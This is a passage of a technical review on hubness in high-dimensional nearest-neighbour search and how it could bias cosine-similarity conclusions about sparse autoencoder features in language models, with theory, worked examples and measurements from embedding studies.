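# Hubness and similarity-based claims about the features learned by sparse autoencoders

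## Learned features and the comparisons made between them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts are called features, and a single SAE can have tens of thousands of them, sometimes millions. Because that is too many to read through, researchers search them by similarity. They look up the features closest to one they care about, or search one SAE for the counterpart of a feature in another, and draw conclusions from what they find.

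High-dimensional data can contain hubs, points that appear among the nearest neighbours of far more points than average, often without resembling them. This is a known weakness of nearest-neighbour searches. If the features of an SAE include hubs, some conclusions about which features are the same, and which have split into others, could result from the search method and be weak evidence about the language model.

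### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations, and each layer computes a new vector for each token. Most of these numbers don't stand for one recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early account of SAEs from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

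Their suggested explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. With more properties than that, some directions must overlap, and reading off one property also picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm as long as few of the properties are present at once.

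An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each learned feature:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

Here w_i is the feature's list of encoder weights, b and c_i are constants that training also sets, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The result is the activation of feature i on that input, and the feature "fires" when it is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

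x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Each d_i is a decoder direction, the vector that feature i adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The SAE's dictionary is the full set of these directions, and its width is the number of directions in the set.

Training balances reconstructing the original vector closely against keeping few features active on any one input. Bricken and colleagues encourage sparsity by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. A newer design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Some penalty or limit of this kind is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can write the same vector as a sum in infinitely many ways, and only the sparse sums are likely to be readable.

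Decoder directions usually have length one. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, rescale them after every training step, and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which does not involve language, uses the same convention. Otherwise, training could lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. Because the lengths are fixed, comparing two decoder directions shows only how their orientations differ, not how strongly or how often their features fire.

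Researchers choose the width of the dictionary. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, lists a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only about 12 million features ever fire. These widths don't measure how many things the language models represent. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because researchers have yet to show whether an SAE's units correspond to anything the model itself uses.

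A feature's decoder direction can also be a poor guide to when it fires. The encoder weights set when a feature fires, and the decoder direction sets what it adds to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give an example from an SAE of about 65,000 features. One feature fires on definite articles ("the") and another on possessives ("whose", "'s"). In their sample the features fired 316 and 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Yet their decoder directions are similar, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the model's score for the same target word. Whether they count as one feature or two depends on whether one compares their decoder directions or when they fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a decoder direction can be right while its feature almost never fires, because the TopK selection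 keeps picking other features instead.

### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

Most comparisons use the decoder. The forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* relays an explanation from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that the decoder direction defines what the feature does downstream, whereas training shapes the encoder weights partly to avoid interference from other features.

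The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length one it equals their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is also tied to ordinary distance. For any vectors a and b,

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 a·b

and if both have length one, the right-hand side is 2 − 2 cos(a, b). A higher cosine therefore always means a shorter distance, and ranking the features around a given one by cosine or by distance produces the same list. Perpendicular directions are about 1.41 apart, and directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 0.77 apart. (The equivalence breaks if one ignores the sign of the cosine, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does. Opposite directions then count as perfectly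 similar while being as far apart as they can get.)

The k nearest neighbours of a feature are the k other features with the highest cosine to it. Every feature therefore has a nearest neighbour, even if its cosine with every other feature is low. The relation isn't always mutual. Among the compass directions north, north-east and east-north-east, the nearest neighbour of north is north-east, 45 degrees away, but the nearest neighbour of north-east is east-north-east, 22.5 degrees away. In a dictionary with thousands of directions, the definition allows one direction to be the nearest neighbour of hundreds of others while having only one nearest neighbour itself.

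Cosine similarity between features tracks similarity in meaning moderately well. Zhang and Wang had a language model write an explanation of what each feature fires on, then measured how similar the explanations were. Features with closer decoder directions tended to have more similar explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42. This correlation is high enough to show a tendency across a dictionary, but cosine similarity can easily be misleading for individual pairs.

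### Splitting and absorption

Two phenomena often appear when researchers compare SAEs. The first is feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature of a smaller dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a small SAE that might have a single "mathematics" feature that fires on any mathematical text, while a larger one might have separate features for algebra and geometry. Bricken and colleagues, who introduced the term, found that a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into three as the dictionary grew from 512 features to 4,096. One tended to fire on letters, another tended to fire on digits, and the third fired on strings that encode ordinary text.

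A feature in a larger SAE can have more than one parent in a smaller SAE, so splitting doesn't always form a tree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a small SAE with three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, so that "blue square" needs one active feature instead of two. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found cases in which a parent lost to splitting came back in a still larger dictionary. They also found that about 70% of the features in their dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger size they trained, up to 131,072.

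Feature absorption is a different kind of failure, in which a general feature doesn't fire on some inputs where it should because a narrower feature has taken over its direction there. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that generally fires on words starting with S but not on "short". A feature specific to "short" fires instead and supplies the information that the word starts with S.

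This is advantageous because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Shi and colleagues work through the arithmetic, shown here with directions of length one. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, and the activation vector for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features, each with an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2. If the "short" feature's decoder direction is tilted to point halfway between the two, that feature alone can reconstruct the vector exactly with an activation of about 1.41, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The "starts with S" feature still works as before on every other word starting with S, so someone looking at its strongest examples would notice nothing wrong.

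In this idealised case the tilted feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, high enough to show up in any search. The cosine can be much lower in trained SAEs. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect words starting with S and used its direction as the reference. The "short" feature's cosine with that direction was only 0.12. The feature fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the general feature would, so a small component along the S direction is enough to stand in for the general feature. Absorption can therefore occur at cosines too low to stand out in a neighbour search.

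### What researchers conclude from similarity

The most common conclusion is that two features are the same. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared between two training runs if its best match in the other run has a cosine of at least 0.7, a rule they take from Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. This threshold seems demanding, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, but several features can have the same best match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows this, because it takes less computation than one-to-one pairing and, in the paper's own check, gave nearly the same set of matched features. Zhang and Wang apply a similar rule within a single dictionary, calling two features redundant at a decoder cosine of 0.7.

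A low best match supports the claim that a feature is new. Leask and colleagues compare each feature of a larger SAE with all those of a smaller one and call it novel if its highest cosine similarity falls below a threshold. They use 0.7 for their GPT-2 dictionaries and 0.4 for those of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. The rule has an empirical basis, because when they added features from the larger GPT-2 dictionary to the smaller one, those below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction and those above it tended to harm it. Still, the threshold came from exploratory analysis, and the difference between the two values suggests that a given cosine doesn't mean the same thing in every dictionary.

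Researchers also compare decoder directions to infer how broad features relate to more specific ones. Leask and colleagues link features across the two dictionaries wherever the cosine exceeds the threshold. A feature in the smaller dictionary that links to two more specific features in the larger one appears to have split into them. Bricken and colleagues instead compared features' activations on the same tokens to trace how their mathematical features became more specific, so a hub among decoder directions couldn't have affected that result.

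Cosine similarity is also used to group features into clusters. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) took an SAE with 65,536 features for the language model Mistral 7B, linked each feature to its k closest by cosine and cut the weak links. This left about 2,700 clusters, including one for the days of the week. Changing k made little difference, but the cut-off mattered a good deal. Everything merged into one cluster when it was too low, and every feature stood alone when it was too high. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does not use k. It links any two Mistral 7B features with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treats each connected group as a cluster. Under that rule, two features that are not similar to each other can end up in the same cluster if a chain of other features connects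 them.

Much informal work also starts from a neighbour list. Feature pages on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, have the heading "Top Features by Cosine Similarity". On one page, for a feature that fires on the word "similar", the comparison is with the other features of the same dictionary. Users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors on the site, and many pages include explanations that a language model wrote from the inputs on which the feature fires most strongly. A reader who can't tell what a feature means will naturally look at its neighbours for a hint.

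If a few features are near everything, the conclusions that need only a ranking are more likely to fail than those that also need a minimum cosine. A list of nearest features does not guard against this, since a hub could top thousands of lists with a cosine of 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 would exclude that hub, and a threshold of 0.4 would too, though it would let through more hubs than 0.7 would.

Even with a threshold, two features that match the same third feature can be unrelated to each other. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features can each be that close to a third and still be 91 degrees apart. A hub with cosines that high could therefore be mistaken for the counterpart of features that have nothing in common, or for the parent of unrelated features. It could also make a new feature look familiar or join separate clusters into one. Whether trained dictionaries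 contain hubs strong enough to do any of this has to be measured.

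## Theory: why a few points become the nearest neighbour of many

The k-occurrence of a point x, written N_k(x), is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. A set of n points has n neighbour lists with k places each, so the average k-occurrence is always k. Data sets differ in how evenly these places are distributed among the points. A hub has a k-occurrence far above k, and an antihub has a k-occurrence of zero. With k = 10, a hub that appears in 500 lists takes up 490 more places than the average, which leaves 490 fewer for the other points.

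Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, summarise the unevenness in one number, the skewness of the k-occurrences:

skewness = average of (N_k(x) − k)³ / σ³

where σ is the standard deviation of the k-occurrences. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives the large ones most of the weight. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero, and a distribution in which a few points fill many lists has a large positive one. Hubness means a strong skew of this kind.

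In low dimensions, a point cannot be the nearest neighbour of many others. The maximum is two on a line, five in a plane, and eleven in three-dimensional space. This limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it leaves hubs possible in a space of hundreds of dimensions, but it doesn't explain why they would form.

### Distances become nearly equal

Part of the explanation is distance concentration, the tendency of distances between points to become nearly equal, relative to their size, as dimension grows. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version. Take a fixed number of data points and a query point, and divide each distance from the query by the average distance. If the variance of that ratio goes to zero as the dimension grows, then for any small ε the probability goes to 1 that

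farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance

The condition holds when the coordinates are independent draws from one distribution, because a squared distance is then a sum with one term per dimension, and the total grows faster than its random variation. It can also hold when all the coordinates are correlated. In simulations, Beyer and colleagues found that the contrast between near and far points could fade with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

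They listed exceptions. Distances don't concentrate among points on a diagonal line, which have many coordinates but vary along only one dimension. A query with a nearly exact match in the data also has a meaningful nearest neighbour in any dimension, as does a query inside a tight cluster, though there the meaningful answer is the cluster more than any single member. So concentration isn't a problem for a learned feature with a near-duplicate in another dictionary. It is a problem for features with no close match, because a search returns a nearest neighbour for them too.

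François, Wertz and Verleysen (2007), in *The concentration of fractional distances*, worked out how fast lengths concentrate. For points whose d coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the distance from the centre is about √d, and its standard deviation approaches about 0.71 as d grows. The points therefore lie about 10 ± 0.7 from the centre in 100 dimensions and about 100 ± 0.7 in 10,000 dimensions. The variation shrinks towards zero relative to the average distance but not in absolute terms, so some points remain closer to the centre than others.

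For hubs to form, some points have to be closer than average to many others at once. Concentration of distances alone would not produce hubs, because if all distances were equal apart from independent noise, every point would be equally likely to be another point's nearest neighbour.

### Why central points win

Radovanović and colleagues found that those points lie near the middle of their simulated data. They drew 10,000 points with independent normal coordinates and counted each point's 5-occurrences under Euclidean distance. The skewness of these counts was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. For points spread uniformly in a cube, it rose more slowly, from 0.121 to 1.541 to 5.445. For the normal data, the rank correlation between a point's 5-occurrences and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and about −0.88 in 20.

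Being central is an advantage in any number of dimensions. If c is the mean of the data and q runs over all the points, then for any point a

average of |a − q|² = |a − c|² + average of |q − c|²

The last term is the same for every a, so a point closer to the mean is closer, on average, to the other points. *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2016) points out that this holds for any distribution. It holds even in one dimension, where strong hubs are impossible, so higher dimension must also contribute to hubness.

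Radovanović and colleagues describe what it adds in their Theorem 1. They follow two points as the dimension grows, and keep each at an analogous position. One might always lie at the typical distance from the centre, for instance, and the other always two standard deviations closer in. Write λ₂ and λ₁ for their distances from the centre, and μ(d, λ) for the average distance between a point at distance λ and a random data point in d dimensions. The gap between the two points is

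Δ_d = μ(d, λ₂) − μ(d, λ₁)

The theorem is that, beyond some dimension, Δ_d is positive and Δ_(d+2) is larger than Δ_d. So the central point's advantage over the other point keeps growing, even though its relative position stays the same.

For the two points above, the gap grows modestly, from about 0.59 in 3 dimensions to 0.96 in 100, and levels off at 1. In 100 dimensions, the distances from either point to the rest of the data have a standard deviation of a little under 0.9, so by then the central point is, on average, more than one standard deviation closer to the rest of the data than the other point is.

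In high dimensions, a candidate whose average distance to other points is one standard deviation lower than usual is many times more likely to be a nearest neighbour, because nearest neighbours come from the extreme low end of the distances. With 10,000 candidates, the nearest one is typically three or four standard deviations closer than average. In three dimensions, a lower average distance hardly matters, because a point's nearest neighbour is simply whichever point happens to lie beside it.

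Theorem 1 is about average distances, and Radovanović and colleagues left a formal link to skewness for later work. An older theorem by Newman and Rinott (1985) covers k-occurrences directly, but only in the limit. It depends on a correlation, β. For three random points X, Y and Z, β measures whether X being far from Y on a single coordinate makes X more likely to be far from Z on that coordinate too. If β is zero, no position has an advantage, and the number of points that have a given point as their nearest neighbour follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. If β is positive, the variance of that number goes to infinity, and every point's nearest neighbour comes from a vanishing fraction of the points.

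This result takes the dimension to infinity first and the number of points second. In the opposite order, with far more points than dimensions, the hubs disappear in every setting that mathematicians have studied. A dictionary of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions has about seven directions per dimension, which is far from either limit, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether it has hubs.

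### Clusters and intrinsic dimension

Real data are more clustered than samples from a single bell curve, and their coordinates depend on each other. Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 real data sets to see how much of the theory still holds. One of them, a set of 2,000 handwritten digits described by 216 measurements each, has both properties.

Its hubs tend to lie near the centres of their clusters rather than near the mean of the whole data set. The rank correlation between 10-occurrence and distance from the nearest cluster's centre was −0.69, compared with only −0.11 for distance from the overall mean. The correlation with distance from the cluster centre was also the stronger one in most of the 50 data sets, so this position is typical of hubs.

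The digits also have much less hubness than 216 dimensions would suggest, with a skewness of 0.83. Their estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to preserve the distances between points, is only 8.5. To test whether this explained the low skewness, the researchers shuffled each measurement's values among the digits. This kept each measurement's distribution but removed its connection to the others, raising the intrinsic dimension to the full 216 and the skewness to 5.49. Across all 50 data sets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension.

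If hubness among an SAE's decoder directions also depends on their intrinsic dimension, the number of components in each vector is a poor guide to how much hubness to expect. Directions concentrated in a smaller subspace would behave like points in fewer dimensions. A hub might also be local, such as the most typical member of a large family of related features, and far from the rest of the dictionary.

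### The exception for directions on a sphere

This explanation assumes that some points can be closer to the middle than others. Decoder directions usually have length one, so they lie on a sphere and are all equally far from its centre.

Radovanović and colleagues found no such skew in their simulations when they compared normally distributed data by cosine instead of distance. They argued that cosine ignores length and that normally distributed points favour no direction, so no vector is more central than any other. They did not expect the skew to be absent in most practical settings.

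*Hubs and Hyperspheres* (Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a paper on image classification, proves that the uniform distribution on a sphere has a mean of zero and a density that doesn't change in any direction along the surface. The two usual explanations for hubs, closeness to the mean and a slope in the density, therefore don't apply to this distribution.

Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, measured the effect in simulated normal data at three increasing dimensions. They counted how often each point appeared among the 10 nearest neighbours of other points (its 10-occurrence). The skewness of these counts rose from −0.10 to 2.32 to 11.62 with dimension, but only from 0.05 to 0.27 to 0.37 after they rescaled every point to length one. They also computed the share of neighbour-list places that would have to be reassigned for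 every point to appear equally often. At the highest dimension, rescaling cut this share from 61% to 12%.

The remaining skew is about what chance would produce. If every point were equally likely to be a neighbour, the 10-occurrences would follow a Poisson distribution with mean 10, which has a skewness of 0.32. Some points therefore appear more often than others even without hubness. In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, about 37% would not be the nearest neighbour of any other direction, and the most common nearest neighbour would be shared by about seven directions. Similar counts in a trained dictionary would not be evidence of hubs.

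Unit length is only half of what the exception requires, because the directions must also be spread evenly. Let m be the mean of all the decoder directions. The average cosine between direction d_i and the whole dictionary is then just the dot product d_i · m, and its distance from the mean is given by

|d_i − m|² = 1 + |m|² − 2 d_i · m

If the mean m of the normalised feature vectors is zero, every feature has the same average cosine with the others. Otherwise, features that point more along m are closer to the mean and, on average, to the other features, so the argument about central points applies again. Trosten and colleagues criticise an earlier method because it puts image vectors on a sphere without guaranteeing a mean of zero, so hubs can remain.

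### The dispute over causes

Researchers disagree about whether high dimensionality causes hubness. Radovanović and colleagues call hubness an inherent property of data distributions in high-dimensional space. In a 2013 chapter, *The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?*, Low, Borgelt, Stober and Nürnberger argued instead that the cause is a density gradient, meaning that the data are denser in some places than in others. A point tends to find its nearest neighbour in the denser direction, where there are more candidates, so points near a density peak tend to appear in more neighbour lists.

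The hubs in a uniform cube also fit the gradient explanation. The density is constant inside the cube but drops to zero at the faces, and this drop is a gradient. In high dimensions, almost all of the cube is near a face. The region within 0.05 of a face makes up 27% of a unit cube in 3 dimensions and more than 99.99% in 100 dimensions.

Radovanović and colleagues had come close to this point in 2010, when they called boundaries the counterpart of centrality. They imagined points scattered evenly through unbounded space and marked out one cube. As the dimension grows, the nearest neighbour of a point in the cube almost certainly lies outside it. If the points outside are then deleted, nearly every remaining point has a new nearest neighbour inside the cube, and central points are the most likely to be that neighbour.

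Hara and colleagues, with Radovanović as a co-author, replied in 2016 by accepting the gradient and denying that it is enough. Normal data on a line have a perfectly good density gradient, and nearest neighbours do tend to lie uphill. Still, no point can be the nearest neighbour of more than two others. Strong hubs need both a gradient and enough dimensions for one point to have many followers. As a test, they drew 1,000 normal points in 1,000 dimensions, with a skewness of 2.83, and subtracted from each squared distance the two points' own squared distances from the centre. This flattens the gradient and leaves the number of dimensions alone. The skewness fell to 0.38. (The same correction failed on a mixture of two bell curves, which has no single centre to correct for.)

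The two explanations disagree less than the title of the 2013 chapter suggests. High dimension amplifies unevenness, which must already exist. The gradient is the more useful explanation for decoder directions because it explains how a space of 2,304 dimensions can have no hubs. Whether a dictionary has hubs depends on how unevenly training has spread its directions.

### What random directions would look like

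Judging unevenness requires a baseline. The random-direction baseline is the set of cosines in a dictionary of the same size whose directions are drawn uniformly at random.

The typical size of these cosines follows from symmetry. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, its cosine with any other direction is the other direction's first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. In 2,304 dimensions that is 1/48, or about 0.021.

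A nearest neighbour is the best of many draws, so its cosine is a good deal higher. For large d the cosines closely follow a bell curve. A reasonable estimate of the nearest neighbour's cosine is the level that, on average, exactly one of the other directions exceeds. With 16,384 directions, that means a chance of 1 in 16,384, which on a bell curve lies 3.84 standard deviations out. Dividing 3.84 by 48 gives 0.08. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

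| Directions | Dimensions | Standard deviation of a cosine | Cosine of the nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2,304 | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| about 1 million | 2,304 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 24,576 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.14 |

The nearest neighbour's cosine depends more on dimension than on width. It grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the width, so multiplying the number of directions by 64 raises it by only 0.02. Activations have 768 dimensions in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, so a nearest neighbour at a cosine of 0.14 would be unremarkable in the first model and well above chance in the second.

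The thresholds researchers use to call two features the same are far beyond anything in the table. In 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is about 34 standard deviations from zero. The closest of the 134 million pairs in a random dictionary of 16,384 directions would have a cosine of only about 0.12. Leask and colleagues used thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 (768 dimensions) and 0.4 for Gemma Scope (2,304 dimensions). These may be nearly equally strict, since both are about 19 standard deviations from zero, though the match could be a coincidence.

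### A worked example with one common direction

The following calculation illustrates how much unevenness it takes to make a hub. It uses invented cosines rather than values measured in a trained dictionary.

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions. All but one of the features have a cosine of 0.1 with a common direction, the remaining feature has a cosine of 0.3 with it, and the feature directions are otherwise random. Neither cosine would stand out to someone reading through the dictionary, since 0.1 is an angle of 84 degrees and 0.3 is an angle of 73 degrees.

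The cosine between two features is now the product of their cosines with the common direction, plus a random part. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for two ordinary features and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for an ordinary feature and the special one. The random part has a standard deviation of about 0.02 in both cases, so an ordinary feature's cosine with the special feature is on average 0.02, or about one standard deviation, higher than its cosine with another ordinary feature.

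An ordinary feature's nearest ordinary neighbour has a cosine of about 0.01 + 3.84 × 0.0206 = 0.089. To be closer than that, the special feature needs a random part of at least 0.059, which is 3.0 of its standard deviations. The chance of that is about 0.0014, compared with 0.00006 for any one ordinary feature. Multiplying the special feature's chance by 16,384 gives 22 features that have it as their nearest neighbour. Allowing for some features having closer neighbours than others lowers the figure to about 21.

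The special feature is therefore the nearest neighbour of roughly 20 other features, where the average is one. This is three times the highest count for any direction in a random dictionary. It would also appear in about 150 lists of ten nearest neighbours, where the average is 10. The features that have it as a neighbour share nothing with it except a slight tilt common to the whole dictionary.

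The result is sensitive to the starting values. If both cosines double, to 0.2 and 0.6, the special feature becomes the nearest neighbour of about half the dictionary.

Centring removes the effect. The mean of the decoder directions is almost exactly 0.1 times the common direction, because the random parts cancel. Subtracting it leaves the ordinary features with nothing along the common direction, so the special feature's remaining 0.2 no longer brings it closer to any of them. After every vector is rescaled to length one, the special feature is the nearest neighbour of 0.7 features on average, slightly below the mean of 1 across all features. The centred vectors have to be compared by cosine. As Hara and colleagues note, subtracting the same vector from every point doesn't change the distances between points, so ranking the centred vectors by distance without rescaling them would make the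 special feature a hub again.

Centring fails if the example is changed slightly. Suppose half of the ordinary features have a cosine of 0.1 with the common direction and the other half have a cosine of −0.1. The mean is then almost zero, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. The special feature is still the nearest neighbour of almost twenty others, all in the positive half. A dictionary can therefore contain hubs even when its mean is near zero.

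The special feature does not displace neighbours that really are similar. If two ordinary features have a cosine of 0.7, its random part would have to be about 34 standard deviations from the mean to displace either one from the top of the other's list. Centring lowers the cosine of such a pair only from 0.7 to 0.697.

### Does a fixed radius avoid the problem?

Many claims about SAEs rest on a threshold rather than a ranking. Radovanović and colleagues remark in passing that hubness does not occur when one connects all pairs of points within a fixed distance of each other. Ting and Zhu (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, found it unclear why the choice of neighbourhood should make this difference on the same data.

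On one reading, the remark is true by definition. With a fixed radius, being a neighbour is mutual, since if a is within the radius of b, b is within the radius of a. So no point can be a neighbour of hundreds of others while having only a few neighbours itself, as it can with k nearest neighbours. But some points can still have far more neighbours than others, and this is the inequality that matters when deciding which features match.

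We can test the remark on the worked example. With a cut-off at the baseline value of 0.08, an ordinary feature has about 6 neighbours and the special one has about 94. At 0.10, the special feature has about 3 and the others average 0.1, which is a larger relative imbalance. So near the baseline, a fixed radius produces neighbour counts as skewed as those from a ranking. By 0.15, no feature has random neighbours, including the special one, and only truly similar pairs remain.

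A strict cosine threshold fails only if the common direction is much stronger than in this example. Two features that share only that direction would each need a cosine of about 0.63 with it to have a cosine of 0.4 with each other. To reach 0.7, each would need about 0.84, and the two features would then point mostly the same way.

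## Measured hubness in embeddings and language-model representations

Researchers have counted k-occurrences in many kinds of data, including vectors from inside language models, but no one appears to have published such counts for a trained SAE dictionary. The closest evidence comes from these other vectors, among which hubs are common even when every vector has length one, though some hubs are good neighbours.

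### Four measures of hubness

Skewness, defined in the previous section, is a long-established measure of hubness. Three other measures are also in use.

The Robin Hood index is the measure that Nielsen and Hansen used in their simulations, the share of neighbour-list places that would have to change hands to make all k-occurrences equal:

Robin Hood index = (sum of |N_k(x) − k| over all n points) / 2nk

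The factor of 2 is there because moving a place from one point to another reduces both the first point's surplus and the second point's shortfall. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) presents a software package that computes both this index and skewness. The package's documentation, *Hubness analysis*, gives an invented example with an index of 0.56 and describes that as rather high.

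The antihub share is the proportion of points with a k-occurrence of zero. The top-1% ratio is the average k-occurrence of the most frequent 1% of points, divided by k. A ratio of 5 means that these points appear in five times as many nearest-neighbor lists as the average point.

The table gives approximate values of all four measures, calculated from the Poisson distribution, for the case where every point is equally likely to be a neighbour. The last column adds one hub to a dictionary of 16,384 directions. Like the special feature in the worked example, this hub appears in 150 lists of ten neighbours.

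| Measure | Chance, k = 1 | Chance, k = 5 | Chance, k = 10 | k = 10, with one hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 4.7 |
| Robin Hood index | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Antihub share | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Top-1% ratio | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Only skewness reveals the single hub, because the other measures average over so many directions that one hub barely changes them. But skewness can fail to show inequality spread across many points. If half the points appear in 15 lists each and the other half in 5, the distribution is symmetric, so its skewness is zero, while the Robin Hood index is 0.25, twice the chance value.

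The choice of k also matters, because an antihub share of 1% would be far above chance with k = 10 but far below it with k = 1.

These numbers don't depend on what the points represent, so they can't show whether a hub resembles the points that have it as a neighbour.

### Hubs in data sets and embeddings

Hubness ranged from none to a great deal across the 50 data sets that Radovanović and colleagues examined. Skewness ran from −0.15 for handwritten digits described by six measurements to 8.80 for 2,000 film reviews described by how often each of 11,885 words appeared in them.

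The researchers used cosine instead of distance for eight of the 50 sets, most of them texts. All eight had a skewness of at least 1.17, above the chance value of 0.32, and two of them were the most skewed of all 50. Cosine had produced no skew in the simulations with normal data, so the directions of real data are evidently not spread evenly.

Intrinsic dimension correlated strongly with skewness across the 50 sets, but it is only a rough guide to hubness in an individual set. The estimated intrinsic dimension was 55 for the film reviews and 3,226 for a collection of newsgroup messages, whose skewness was only 1.98.

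More recent measurements cover embeddings, the vectors that a trained network computes for images, sounds or texts so that similar items end up close together. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) measured hubness in 17 combinations of a network and a data set, all but one of them for images, with k = 5. Hubness was weakest for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, embedded by a network called DINOv2. The top 1% of these images appeared 4.4 times as often as the average image, and 10% of the images were antihubs. Hubness was strongest for pictures of bedrooms embedded by an older network, where the ratio was 16.6 and the antihub share was 31%. By chance, the ratio would be about 2.4 and the antihub share about 0.7%.

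Salvy and colleagues also rescaled every embedding to length one, which reduced hubness but left a good deal of it. Across the 17 combinations, the average top-1% ratio fell from 8.8 to 6.0 and the average antihub share fell from 20% to 12%.

Text embeddings can have hubs too. Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Are we describing the same sound?*, embedded only 150 words that listeners had used to describe piano performances. With k = 8, the four models they tested for hubness had skewness from 1.12 to 1.97 and Robin Hood indices from 0.24 to 0.39, against 0.37 and 0.13 for a random baseline. The cosine similarity between two words was rarely below 0.7 and averaged more than 0.8. A threshold of 0.7, which some SAE researchers use to decide that two features are the same, would have matched almost every pair of words.

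### Next-token prediction

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters (Pythia, OLMo, OPT, Mistral and Llama). They took 50,000 passages, or "contexts", from each of three text collections (Bookcorpus, WikiText-103 and Pile10k). Each context was 20 words or punctuation marks long and could start or stop mid-sentence. They set k to 10 and defined a hub as a point with a k-occurrence of at least 100.

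They began with the comparison a language model makes to predict the next token. The model computes a vector for the context and takes its dot product with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, stored as a row of the unembedding matrix. The softmax function then turns the dot products into probabilities that add up to 1. If we define the distance from a context to a token as 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, a context's ten nearest neighbours are its ten most likely next tokens.

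Nielsen and colleagues proved that these distances do not concentrate as the dimension grows, unless the model's probabilities for all tokens approach the same value. With v tokens, the probabilities average 1/v, so the average distance is 1 − 1/v in any number of dimensions. The variance of the distances is the average of (p − 1/v)² over the token probabilities p. It approaches zero only if every probability approaches 1/v, and a trained model's probabilities are far from equal.

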